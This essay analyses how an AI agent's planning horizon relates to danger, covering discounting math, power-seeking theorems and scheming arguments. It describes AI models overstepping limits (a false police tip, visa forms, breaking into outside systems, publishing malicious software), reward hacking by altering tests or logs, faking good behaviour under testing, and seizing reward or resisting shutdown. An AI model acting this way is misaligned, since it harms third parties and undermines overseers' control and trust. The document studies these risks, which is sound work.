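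The result also implies that an agent is consistent if it counts all rewards up to a fixed date, such as the end of an episode, but not if it always counts only the rewards in the next H steps, because the end of that window moves forward with each step.

Lattimore and Hutter show that an agent with a moving window can wait forever and earn nothing. In their example, the agent can stop and collect a reward or wait for a slightly larger one: 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after, and so on. If it counts only the current step and the next, it always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects. With geometric discounting at γ = 0.9, it would wait two steps and take 3/4. Game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth and so have a moving window, but this seems to cause serious trouble only rarely in practice, presumably because few games have rewards arranged like this.

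Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, produced a similar failure in a simulation. Their agent could take 4 points at any step or work towards 1,000 points that arrived after six steps. With one setting of hyperbolic discounting, it planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then go for the large one. It never pursued the large reward and finished 200 steps with 792 points, while a far-sighted agent earned 33,000. Agents with geometric discounting never reversed a plan. They took the small rewards when γ was 0.4 or less and went for the large ones when it was 0.6 or more.

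An agent can also become more far-sighted with age without reversing its plans. Under power discounting, the weight of a reward falls as a power of the date it arrives, and the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. Lamont and colleagues ran such an agent on the same task. It took only the small rewards for about 100 steps, then began to pursue some of the large ones, and by the end pursued only the large ones.

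### Caring, searching and predicting

The discount factor determines how far into the future an agent cares about rewards, but not how far ahead it searches or can predict. For example, a forester who plants an oak for shade in a hundred years may plan in detail for only a few seasons and rely on weather forecasts that are useful for about a week.

Planning depth is the number of steps an agent searches or simulates before it acts. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis on software for demonstrating theoretical agents, makes it a separate setting from the discount function. In one demonstration, an agent with a planning depth of six steps is looking for a source of reward in a maze. One tile in the maze would let the agent alter its own perceptions so that every reward appears to be the maximum. Once that tile is within six steps, the agent stops looking for the original source and heads straight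 for the tile, because its search can now reach it. The agent's preferences have not changed. Similarly, the agent in Lamont and colleagues' work needed a depth of at least seven for its search to reach the 1,000 points, whatever its discount function.

The opposite combination is also common. Many trained agents do no search when they act, and instead take the actions that led to high discounted reward in training. Such an agent can have a planning depth of zero and still take account of consequences hundreds of steps away.

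How far ahead an agent can predict depends on its model of the world. If each predicted step is right 95% of the time and errors are never corrected, all the steps in a twenty-step prediction are right only 36% of the time. A model may also be more reliable in some states than in others. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes an agent that learns how quickly its model's errors build up around each state and searches further where the model is more reliable. It learned considerably more efficiently than the methods it was compared with.

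### Why a shorter horizon can do better

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that an agent that has learned its model from limited data can get better long-run results by planning with a shorter horizon, even when it has enough computing power for a long one. The paper distinguishes the evaluation discount factor, which is part of the task and is used to measure how well the agent has done, from the planning discount factor, which the designer may choose freely.

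The reason is overfitting, in which a learner mistakes accidents in its data for real patterns. An agent that plans with γ = 0 takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so errors in its model of what happens next cannot affect its choice. As γ rises, the choice depends more on the model. Jiang and colleagues measure this by counting the policies that could be optimal under some model, given fixed rewards. At γ = 0 there is only one, barring ties. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are at least 256 out of 1,024 possible policies when γ is close enough to 1. With more candidates, a bad one is more likely to look best by accident.

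They also prove a limit on how much reward the agent loses compared with the best policy. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ R_max × [1/(1 − γ_eval) − 1/(1 − γ)] + [2R_max/(1 − γ)²] × √(ln(2SAN/δ) ÷ 2n)

Here γ_eval is the evaluation factor, γ the planning factor and R_max the largest possible reward. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and n is the number of times the agent has observed each action in each state. The first term is the loss from short-sightedness, which equals the difference between the two total weights times R_max. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. If γ_eval is 0.99, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the first term from 90 times R_max to zero but multiplies the second by at least 100. More data shrinks the second term, so the best γ rises.

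The formula explains the direction of the effect but is too loose for choosing γ. With 10 states, 2 actions and 50 observations of each, the second term at γ = 0.99 far exceeds the largest loss the agent could suffer. The experiments are better evidence of how much the effect matters. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of this size and judged the agents at γ_eval = 0.99. The best planning factor rose with the amount of data but stayed below about 0.65 on average. This means that agents judged over about 100 steps did best, on average, when they planned over fewer than three.

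Planning depth showed the same pattern. In a rock-collecting game, an agent had an accurate model but could simulate only a sample of the possible futures before each move. An intermediate depth always scored best, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated futures rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

Later work supports the main finding. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and *POMRL* (2022) both find that the best planning horizon lengthens as the model improves. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, extend the argument to agents that see only part of the state. They start from the fact that, in a finite environment, the optimal policy stops changing once γ exceeds some threshold. In the second fork above, the threshold is about 0.72, so raising γ further has no benefit and exposes the agent to more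 errors in its model. When they merged states in 10,000 random environments so that the agent could tell fewer states apart, the threshold tended to fall. An agent that could not distinguish any states did best with γ = 0.

Lefebvre and Durand also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart. With perfect sensors, the longest horizon they tried worked best. With slightly noisy sensors, shorter horizons sometimes did better, and with very noisy ones no horizon worked.

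Even when the model is accurate, the loss from planning over a short horizon depends on the environment. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari) examines this case. One property it uses is how much the agent's actions affect which state comes next. If the actions have no effect on the next state, as when an online shop's recommendation today does not influence what its customers want tomorrow, a myopic agent loses nothing.

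A designer may therefore give an agent a short planning horizon only because its model is poor. That reason weakens as the model improves, so later versions may plan further ahead.

### Laidlaw's effective horizon

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) use "effective horizon" differently, to mean the depth a very simple kind of lookahead needs to find the best policy in a given task. This describes the difficulty of the task rather than the preferences of an agent, and it has nothing to do with discounting.

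The simple method tries every possible sequence of k actions from the current state. After each sequence it acts at random until the episode ends, repeats this m times and averages the total rewards. It then takes the first action of the sequence with the best average, and does the same at the next step. If there are A actions to choose from, Laidlaw's effective horizon is

H = k + log_A m

using the k that makes H smallest and the smallest m that gives at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. For an episode of T steps, the method needs T² × Aᴴ steps of experience. In the worst case, learning takes about T × Aᵀ/2 steps, so a task is much easier than the worst case when H is much smaller than T.

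For example, an agent might have to set a lock's twenty switches one at a time. If the only reward comes from opening the lock, random play almost never succeeds, and H is close to 20. If the agent instead receives one point at the end for each correct switch, setting the first switch correctly rather than incorrectly raises the average final score from 9.5 to 10.5, even if the agent sets the rest at random. About twenty random trials per option are enough to detect such differences, so H is only about 5. The agent still has to value a reward twenty steps away, but can earn it without searching that far ahead.

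To test whether H predicts anything about real learning, Laidlaw and colleagues built a dataset called BRIDGE. It contains 155 tasks from Atari games, Procgen (a set of generated video games) and simple grid worlds, with episodes of 10 to 200 steps. For each task they listed every reachable state, sometimes tens of millions of them. They trained two standard learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, for five million steps on each task. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 tasks and DQN in 117.

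In about two-thirds of the tasks, an agent could act optimally by always picking the action that would lead to the highest average reward if all later actions were random. This property was closely related to success.

| Is one step of lookahead with random play optimal? | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 tasks | 24 tasks |
| No | 15 tasks | 36 tasks |

Estimates of learning time based on H had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the actual time for PPO and 0.74 for DQN. Worst-case estimates had correlations of only 0.24 and 0.15. Estimates from an earlier measure, the number of steps of reward one must consider if everything later is ignored, correlated fairly well, at 0.69 and 0.58. But for PPO they were typically wrong by a factor of about 100,000, compared with 31 for H. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, for example, H is at most 10.2. Both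 algorithms solved it in under 1.5 million steps, whereas the worst-case estimate is about 10²⁵.

The results cover only tasks without randomness, and calculating H requires a complete table of the task's states, which nobody has for most real problems. H also doesn't account for generalization, an agent's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. Within those limits, the BRIDGE results are good evidence that a learning algorithm can often master a long task without searching deeply, if random play gives some indication of which early actions are better.

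## The view that a long horizon is what makes an AI dangerous

Money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, but getting them takes effort that an agent could have put into the goal itself. Preventing a shutdown similarly takes effort now, and the benefit comes from the later steps the agent would otherwise have missed. An agent that gives no weight to later steps has no reason to gather resources or prevent a shutdown, however clever it is. Some writers conclude that a long horizon is what makes a capable AI system dangerous.

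People who call a long horizon dangerous sometimes mean the ability to plan far ahead and sometimes mean caring about distant outcomes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that AI systems that can plan over long periods are particularly dangerous, because a plan for taking control of humanity would probably be complex and take a long time. The essay *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* similarly argues that most deception requires foresight unless it is obvious. Most of the formal work concerns the second meaning, because an agent that could plan a takeover would still need a reason to want one.

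### What a delayed payoff is worth

Suppose an agent can pay a cost c now and receive 1 extra unit of reward at every step from step 20 onward. With a discount factor of γ, the extra rewards are worth

γ²⁰ + γ²¹ + γ²² + … = γ²⁰/(1 − γ)

and the investment is worthwhile if this exceeds c.

| γ | Value now of 1 unit per step from step 20 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000002 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.99 | 82 |
| 0.999 | 980 |

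If the cost is 10 units, agents with γ = 0.5 or 0.9 decline and an agent with γ = 0.99 invests. The threshold is about γ = 0.96. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the total discount weight ten times larger, but it makes this investment 67 times more valuable because the agent also discounts the twenty-step wait less.

A short-sighted agent has practically no reason to spend twenty steps building up resources, but it may have some reason to stop a shutdown that is about to happen. If an agent earns 1 unit of reward per step and someone is about to switch it off, staying on is worth γ/(1 − γ), which is 1 unit at γ = 0.5, 9 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. A large enough reward can still outweigh the discount over twenty steps. At γ = 0.5, the agent would build up resources if the later reward per step were more than 524,288 times the reward it gave up to do so.

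A fixed cut-off, unlike a discount, counts all rewards equally up to a certain step and ignores the rest. An agent with a cut-off at step 100 values the investment at 81 units. If its episode ends before step 20, the investment is worth nothing to it, however large the payoff. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that plans only N steps ahead and so never invests in new capabilities that pay off later than that. Mistakes in its reward function about the far future would do no immediate harm. People could also exploit its short horizon if they had to fight it.

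### What the power-seeking theorems need

The calculation takes for granted that the investment pays off. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to prove that gaining power helps with most goals. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

power(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

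Here V(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent cannot change where it starts. The factor in front converts the total into an average reward per step.

Suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave, such as being shut down, has a power of 1/2. If the agent can settle in the better of two states, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. Turner and colleagues also consider a state where the agent can stay or visit a neighbouring state, but must return immediately after each visit. Its power is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). When γ is close to 0, this is about 2/3, the same as if the agent could settle in the neighbouring state. It falls to 0.58 as γ approaches 1, because a far-sighted agent takes the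 forced returns into account.

Turner and colleagues make "most goals" precise by considering every way of shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states. A result holds for most reward functions if, for every starting function, at least as many shuffles favour the result as go against it.

Some of Turner and colleagues' theorems hold at every discount factor. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, with the same timing, then the first action gives the agent more power for most reward functions. Under a further condition on which states the agent can reach by other routes, the first action is also optimal for most reward functions. But Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments have such exact symmetries.

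The theorems that apply more widely, including the one about shutdown, are proved for γ = 1. At that value an agent maximizes only its long-run average reward, so where it can end up matters, but not how long it takes to get there. Shutdown is one place to end up, and an agent that keeps running usually has many others. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, a player about to be caught by a ghost has thousands of possible futures if it escapes and only one if it doesn't, so escaping is better for most reward functions.

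A simple example shows why γ matters. An agent can either shut down for good or walk down a corridor for twenty steps without stopping and then settle in one of nine rooms. Every state, including shutdown, has a random reward between 0 and 1. The theorems that hold for every γ don't apply, because shutting down gives the same reward from the next step onward and no route through the corridor does. The corridor states average 0.5 and the best of the nine rooms averages 0.9, so the chance that shutting down is the better choice is 0.5 − 0.4γ²⁰.

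| γ | Chance that shutting down is optimal |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 45% |
| 0.99 | 17% |
| 0.999 | 11% |
| 1 | 10% |

At γ = 1, the agent chooses shutdown only if it has a higher reward than all nine rooms, which happens one time in ten. At γ = 0.5, the agent gives the rooms little weight and chooses shutdown half the time.

Turner and colleagues extend part of the result below γ = 1. Power changes smoothly with γ, so an action that gains power at γ = 1 also gains it when γ is close enough to 1. They don't specify how close, and they leave open whether the result about optimal actions extends in the same way. Their statement that such agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense is a conjecture about γ near 1.

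Which of two states gives an agent more power can depend on the discount factor. For example, one path might offer a choice of three snacks at the next step and then lead to a single room forever, while another leads through one hallway to a choice of three rooms to stay in forever. With random rewards again, the start of the snack path has a power of 0.75 − 0.25γ and the start of the hallway path has 0.5 + 0.25γ. The snack path gives more power when γ is below 0.5, and the hallway path gives more when γ is above 0.5. An agent that seeks power as measured at its own low discount factor may therefore give up the long-term options that people worry about.

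### Power in mazes

*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022) calculated power in small simulated mazes to see how it changes with the horizon. Harris began with a single agent in a maze of 31 cells and varied the discount factor γ from 0.01 to 0.99. At γ = 0.01, only the immediate surroundings mattered. All the junctions had about the same power, corridor cells had less, and dead ends had the least. As γ rose, power became concentrated in a few cells near the centre. Two junctions might have the same number of exits, but the agent could reach any cell within seven steps from one, while some cells were at least ten steps from the other. A larger maze of 220 cells gave a similar pattern.

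If far-sighted agents all value the same few places, they may end up competing for them. Harris thought the single-agent results only hinted at this, so he and Suo added a second agent. One agent stood for a human and learned first. The other stood for a powerful AI and learned while the human's behaviour stayed fixed. They gave the two agents unrelated goals and measured the correlation between the agents' power across all possible positions. A negative correlation means that positions that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

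| | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| The agents can share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| They cannot share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

These figures don't show that a longer horizon generally makes conflict worse. When the agents could share a cell, the far-sighted pair was less opposed than the short-sighted pair, and when they couldn't, the two pairs were equally opposed.

The more worrying result came when the agents couldn't share a cell. Short-sighted agents both preferred to keep away from each other, but at γ = 0.99 the AI agent had the most power in positions from which it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. Harris and Suo report that this appeared fairly suddenly somewhere above γ = 0.9, although they didn't publish the data for this. At γ = 0.9 the rule-of-thumb horizon is ten steps, roughly the distance across the maze, so the threshold would probably differ in a maze of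 another size.

Harris adds that the AI agent had more power when it could block the corridor than when it was doing so, because standing there restricts its own movements. Power is an average over random goals, so the experiments show which positions would be useful to an agent, but not what an agent with a particular goal would do.

### Agents that plan for the long term

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including the leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, base their argument on a particular goal, maximizing reward, instead of averaging over random goals. They are concerned with "long-term planning agents", which they define as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer those they expect to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Michael Cohen, the first author, explained the underlying argument in an interview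 with the Center for AI Policy.

Cohen's argument starts with an agent that learns from rewards people give it. If it understands the world at least as well as people do, it will consider that it might get high reward by tampering with the process that delivers the reward. If it would lose little by testing this, a rational agent will try it. If it finds a way to take control, it can set its reward to the maximum, and its main remaining task is to prevent interference. It can never reduce the risk of interference to zero, but it can always reduce it a little further by using more energy and resources. Cohen thinks human extinction would be a likely side effect.

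The last step depends heavily on the horizon, because a far-sighted agent would give up a lot of reward to remove a threat that a short-sighted one would ignore. Suppose the agent gets 1 unit of reward per time step and has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each time step of losing control for good, after which it earns nothing. Eliminating that risk is worth about 0.002 units at γ = 0.5, 0.09 at γ = 0.9 and 9 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.999 it is worth about 500, half the total discounted reward the agent could earn without the risk.

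Cohen has also proposed a design in which the agent could be very intelligent and still have no reason to seek power in the outside world. The agent works in a sealed room with a human operator and maximizes only its reward in the current episode. To open the door, the operator has to press a button that ends the episode before any information gets out. The agent may understand how it could affect the rest of the world, but nothing that happens there can change its reward. The drawback is that such an agent could not interact quickly with the wider economy.

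Testing whether a long-term planner is dangerous is difficult because, as CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024) explains, developers must find out whether it would escape without giving it the chance to do so. A fake opportunity is safe, but a capable agent may recognize it as a test and behave well in order to be released. The press release *Governance frameworks should address the prospect of AI systems* (2024) says that testing a sufficiently capable long-term planner is likely to be "either dangerous or uninformative". Cohen expects that tricking agents would work for years, and produce many reassuring papers, until an agent saw through the trick.

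This problem also comes partly from the long horizon. An agent that behaves well in a test gives up an apparent opportunity now and benefits after its release. If it gives no weight to anything after the test, it has no reason to wait.

Cohen accepts that some long-term planning agents would be harmless or even wonderful. But he claims that nobody knows how to build a highly capable one that would reliably decline to take control, so the article proposes banning such agents for now. In 2024 he and his co-authors did not think any existing system was capable enough to pose this danger.

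### Goals that outlast the episode

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, defines a schemer as an AI that behaves well in training so that it can gain power later. Carlsmith lists three requirements for scheming. The AI must understand that it is in training and what training rewards. It must have a beyond-episode goal, meaning it cares about what happens after the episode ends. And it must expect high reward now to help it, or other AIs, gain power to achieve that goal.

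Whether a goal is a beyond-episode goal depends on what counts as an episode. Carlsmith uses the "incentivized episode", the period after an action over which training directly pressures the AI to care about consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, this period cannot be longer than six months, because nothing after 1 July can affect the training. It may be much shorter. If training rewards an AI for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes, the incentivized episode is ten minutes. The AI might still learn a goal of collecting as many coins as possible over all time, which would be a beyond-episode goal.

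Developers often use "episode" for any convenient unit, such as one game of chess or one conversation. Carlsmith warns that this unit may be shorter than the incentivized episode. For example, a language model produces text one small piece, or token, at a time. Calling each prediction an episode would make the unit too short, because training also rewards the model for processing the current token in ways that help it predict later ones.

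In a harder case, a manager rewards an AI each day for decisions that look good for the company's profits over ten years. If the manager judges well enough, the AI might get the most reward by trying to maximize long-term profit. Carlsmith still counts this as a beyond-episode goal, because the manager's predictions affect the training, but the later profits never do. He admits that the boundary is hard to define precisely. Short episodes therefore don't guarantee short-term goals, even when training works as intended.

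Scheming requires a goal that extends beyond the current episode, because its benefits come after the episode ends. An AI that wants only reward in the current episode may well deceive people to get it, but gains nothing from having power next year. The goal also has to extend far enough, since an AI that cares only about the next week has little reason to join a plan that would take five years to succeed.

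In a discussion of *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, a commenter applied similar reasoning to AI training, arguing that covert power-seeking should appeal to an AI only if it benefits the AI within the period that training counts. The commenter thought this period was still short, but agreed that training might produce longer-term desires by accident.

Carlsmith's gut estimate of the probability of scheming is about 25% for a goal-directed AI that is somewhat better than human level, understands its situation, and has been trained by standard methods on varied, lengthy real-world tasks. Scheming, as he defines it, requires a goal that extends beyond the episode, but some other dangerous behaviour does not. He points out that an AI without such a goal can fake good behaviour or even attempt a takeover to get reward within the episode, especially if the episode is long.

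### How much the theorems prove

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that results like those of Turner and colleagues give little support to the fear of an AI catastrophe. An agent that keeps its options open has power in their sense, but this falls far short of permanently disempowering humanity. An agent can want power without taking extreme steps to get it, just as most people want money but don't rob banks.

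Thorstad also objects to estimating risk by counting reward functions. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. If we shuffle the moral values of these actions at random, helping will usually not have the highest value. But we can't predict from this what a reasonably decent person would do. Similarly, developers don't choose reward functions at random, so the share of possible reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown is not the probability that a real system will avoid it.

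His most original example, Dreamland, replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. The agent then has more ways to end up in Dreamland than outside it, so the same theorems imply that going there is optimal under most reward functions. In the corridor example, ninety such states would contain the best place to settle about 91% of the time, against 9% for the nine rooms. Counting states is a poor guide to a real agent's behaviour if the agent would regard all the sheep as equivalent. If it wouldn't, developers could easily make it harmless by adding such states.

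Thorstad applies the argument to the theorems that hold for every discount factor and sets aside the one about shutdown at γ = 1. But Dreamland is a problem for that theorem too, because it also depends on how many places the agent could end up in. A long horizon makes an agent care about where it ends up, but whether it then avoids shutdown depends on what it values.

Turner and colleagues had already conceded that designers try to choose good reward functions, but warned that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad also objects that the theorems cover only simple, perfectly optimal agents. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner 2022) partly answers this by proving that many other ways of making decisions also tend to lead to power-seeking, as long as changing some setting can redirect them towards different outcomes. The more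 power is at stake, the larger the share of settings that lead to seeking it. But this is still a count of settings, so it doesn't answer the objection about the old lady.

Harris offers a different defence of averaging over goals. In his hypothetical example, an AI whose goal is paperclips and one whose goal is safety pins would both do well to acquire vast computing power first, and their plans would diverge only when they began to use it. The average might therefore be informative about agents with quite specific goals, provided that those goals are ambitious enough to need the computing power.

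Thorstad's objections are weaker against Cohen and colleagues' argument, which doesn't rely on counting reward functions. That argument assumes an agent that cares about its reward above everything else and for a long time. Thorstad would ask why such a capable agent should have no moral motives, and that seems the right question. The delayed-payoff calculation also withstands the objections, because it assumes only that the agent has some goal that more resources would help it achieve.

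It may also be possible to build an agent that cares about the distant future without wanting to stay switched on. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024) describes a proposal to train agents that prefer one course of events to another only if shutdown comes at the same time in both. Such an agent could strongly prefer one year-long plan to another, yet have no preference between running for a year and running for a day. It would therefore have no reason to give up anything to delay its shutdown. It might still want to gather resources, since a year with more of them could go better than a year with fewer.

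## The view that strength is dangerous at any horizon

The view that strength is dangerous at any horizon starts from the fact that an AI system can do permanent damage during an episode even if it gives no weight to anything afterward. How long the damage lasts depends on what the system changed, not on how far ahead it was looking.

Suppose an agent runs a fishing fleet on a lake that holds 1,000 tonnes of fish. The stock left after each harvest grows by a quarter before the next season. The agent can take 200 tonnes every season, which leaves 800 to grow back to 1,000, or it can take all 1,000 at once and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of γ per season, the first policy is worth 200/(1 − γ) and the second 1,000, so an agent with γ below 0.8 empties the lake. The loss is permanent, even though the agent gave little weight to later seasons.

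A longer horizon would have saved the fish, but it made the agent more dangerous in the calculations about resources and shutdown. Fleet size also matters. If the boats can catch only 50 tonnes a season, the stock keeps growing whatever the agent's discount factor.

A short-sighted agent would have little reason to build a large fleet itself, but its owners might build one because they want the fish. Companies likewise give capable AI systems tools and access because they want the work done. Short plans might even be enough for a deliberate takeover. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that AI may gain little advantage over people in long-term planning. One reader replied that a superintelligent AI would then avoid long plans and make short, simple ones in areas where it had an advantage.

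### Reward hacking

Designers usually have to reward something they can measure, which may differ from what they want. Reward hacking means earning high reward through behaviour the designers did not want. For example, a program rewarded for passing a set of tests might alter the tests. Some hacks take many steps, but a single step can be enough.

A stronger search is more likely to find a hack. Suppose 1 in 1,000 possible answers to a task is a hack that scores higher than any honest answer, and an optimizer picks the highest-scoring answer from a random sample.

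| Answers in the sample | Approximate strength | Chance of picking a hack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 bits | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10 bits | 63% |
| 10,000 | 13 bits | 99.995% |

The optimizer is myopic in every row. The result does depend on hacks existing and outscoring honest work. If the designers could remove every hack, a stronger search would find better answers. They don't seem close to doing so. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in September 2026 that reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models advance.

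### How correcting short-term tampering can lengthen the horizon

In *Mechanism 1* (2022), as part of a reply to Barak and Edelman, alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes how reward hacking over short periods could lead developers to create an AI with a long horizon. He imagines an AI that writes software for a business. It knows a great deal about code, servers and users, all learned from quick feedback, but is no better than a person at long-term planning.

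The business can train this AI in two ways. With process-based feedback, people judge the code by reading it and the AI's explanations. With outcome-based feedback, they run the code and judge it by its use of resources and what users report in the first hour. Christiano expects outcomes to be very useful for training, especially once the AI makes decisions that people can't evaluate by reading. But outcome-based feedback also rewards code that makes the first hour look good by hiding faults, tampering with logs or faking user reports.

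Christiano thinks small cases of such tampering are likely and not a big deal. His "wild guess" is a 40% chance that it becomes a significant problem if developers keep using roughly the same techniques. He would welcome this in one respect, because it would give researchers a concrete problem to work on.

He worries about one tempting fix. The business might discover the tampering weeks later because customers have stopped coming back, then label those cases as bad behaviour and train the AI on them. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn only to avoid tampering that people would later discover. In the second case, its goals now extend to what people will find out in the coming weeks, although the business only wanted a short-term task done. If the business then does the same with what it discovers after a year, the AI's horizon may grow to a year. Eventually the only failures left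 would be ones that nobody can correct, such as AI systems permanently taking power from people.

Christiano compares this to overfitting, because the AI has learned to satisfy the check rather than its purpose. He adds that the same thing could happen without training on the discovered cases. Suppose 5% of a company's AI systems have long-term goals and behave well, while the other 95% have short-term goals and tamper whenever it benefits them. Each late check catches and removes 90% of the tamperers. The share with long-term goals then rises to 34% after one check, 84% after two and 98% after three. The checks would favour honest systems just as much, so the outcome depends heavily on whether there were any honest systems at the start.

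One reader objected that this story depends on companies ignoring an obvious warning. The reader argued that even a very capable AI would fail to hide some of its tampering, and that the company using it would suffer much of the harm, as it does with shoddy accounting. Another reader thought most of the harm would fall on society, as with climate change, and expected companies to adopt whatever made the visible failures stop.

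Christiano agreed that risky tampering would almost certainly affect a company's profits. But he pointed out that a company can often fix any problem common enough to affect profits with a little more training, and this fix is what worries him. I think this is a good answer to the first objection. Financial losses give a company a reason to stop the tampering it can see, and after the extra training it will see less tampering whichever lesson the AI has learned. Christiano also thought that well-organized developers could probably test which lesson a model had learned, and that there was a good chance things would work out.

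In this story, an AI with a long horizon still causes the final catastrophe. Strength makes the short horizon unstable, because the AI is good enough at tampering that its developers keep extending the period over which they judge it.

### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes real cases of AI systems overstepping limits during bounded tasks. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in their own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

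Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model claimed to have seen someone "matching the description in the area". The police didn't learn of this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators.

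Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that another model under test submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them.

Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. It attributed most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. The company briefed the White House, notified the agencies and said it was changing its training. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that it also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. In response, the White House told all AI companies that they must disclose and correct such incidents, though Curi and colleagues note that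 it specified no penalties.

None of these actions needed a planning horizon longer than the task. Sending the tip completed an example task, and nothing that happened to the tip afterwards could change how complete that task was. An AI with plans for the following year might have had a reason not to send it, since discovery led to tighter restrictions. Behaviour alone can't rule out longer-term goals, but these cases can be explained without them.

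Submitting the false tip didn't take much strength either, because filling in a web form is easy. The incident is better evidence that a bounded task can have unwanted effects than that strength is dangerous.

Four more serious incidents are a better test. Anthropic analysed them in September. Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises whose instructions wrongly said they had no internet access. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 systems installed, then used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic found "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, but no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempts to evade oversight.

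A 34-hour run requires a lot of persistence and skill, so these models were planning beyond the next step, though they did not appear to pursue anything after the exercise. Their goals seem to have been just as narrow as in the case of the false tip, but their greater capability let them do far more damage.

However, capability did not determine whether a model would do harm. When Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave on the real internet. A research model about as capable as Mythos 5 stopped its attack when it realized its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns from points in the same transcript.

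### Whether strength can be separated from horizon

The dispute would matter much less if strength and a long horizon always came together. Participants in one online debate said Yudkowsky had claimed that a myopic solver cannot solve a hard problem that inherently involves steering distant events. One of them described this as a kind of conservation law. If an AI's plans reliably bring about a specific outcome years from now, something must have reasoned about those years. Splitting the work among many short-sighted systems would not avoid this, because together they would be doing the long-range reasoning.

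The same argument applies to training an AI to imitate a far-sighted thinker. An imitation good enough to be useful may also copy the thinker's willingness to deceive. Evan Hubinger, the alignment researcher on the other side of the debate, replied that developers should train the AI to imitate something that would not deceive them. He also saw no reason why a system with myopic goals could not reason about distant events by deduction, prediction and search, like any other optimizer.

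Carlsmith argues that an AI without long-term goals can do a task that needs long-range optimization. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but don't know how. You ask an AI for a plan and then for each next step as events unfold. The AI cares only about the reward you give it for its latest suggestion. If you can recognize good steps that you couldn't have thought of yourself, the AI's best way to earn reward is to suggest steps that lead to the money.

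Similarly, a machine that cares only about the next click can open the lock with clicking switches. If the clicks were unreliable, the machine would set the switches wrongly and the lock would stay shut. Carlsmith makes the same point about a person who can't tell good plans from bad ones. If the AI can persuade that person to reward plans that won't work, the person ends up with attractive plans that fail, rather than plans designed to help an AI take over.

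Carlsmith's example also assumes that the AI isn't powerful enough to seize control of the process that gives it reward. This matters because he accepts that even an AI with no goal beyond the episode might attempt a takeover. His reply therefore shows that an AI can do long-range work without long-range goals, but not that such an AI would be safe at every level of strength.

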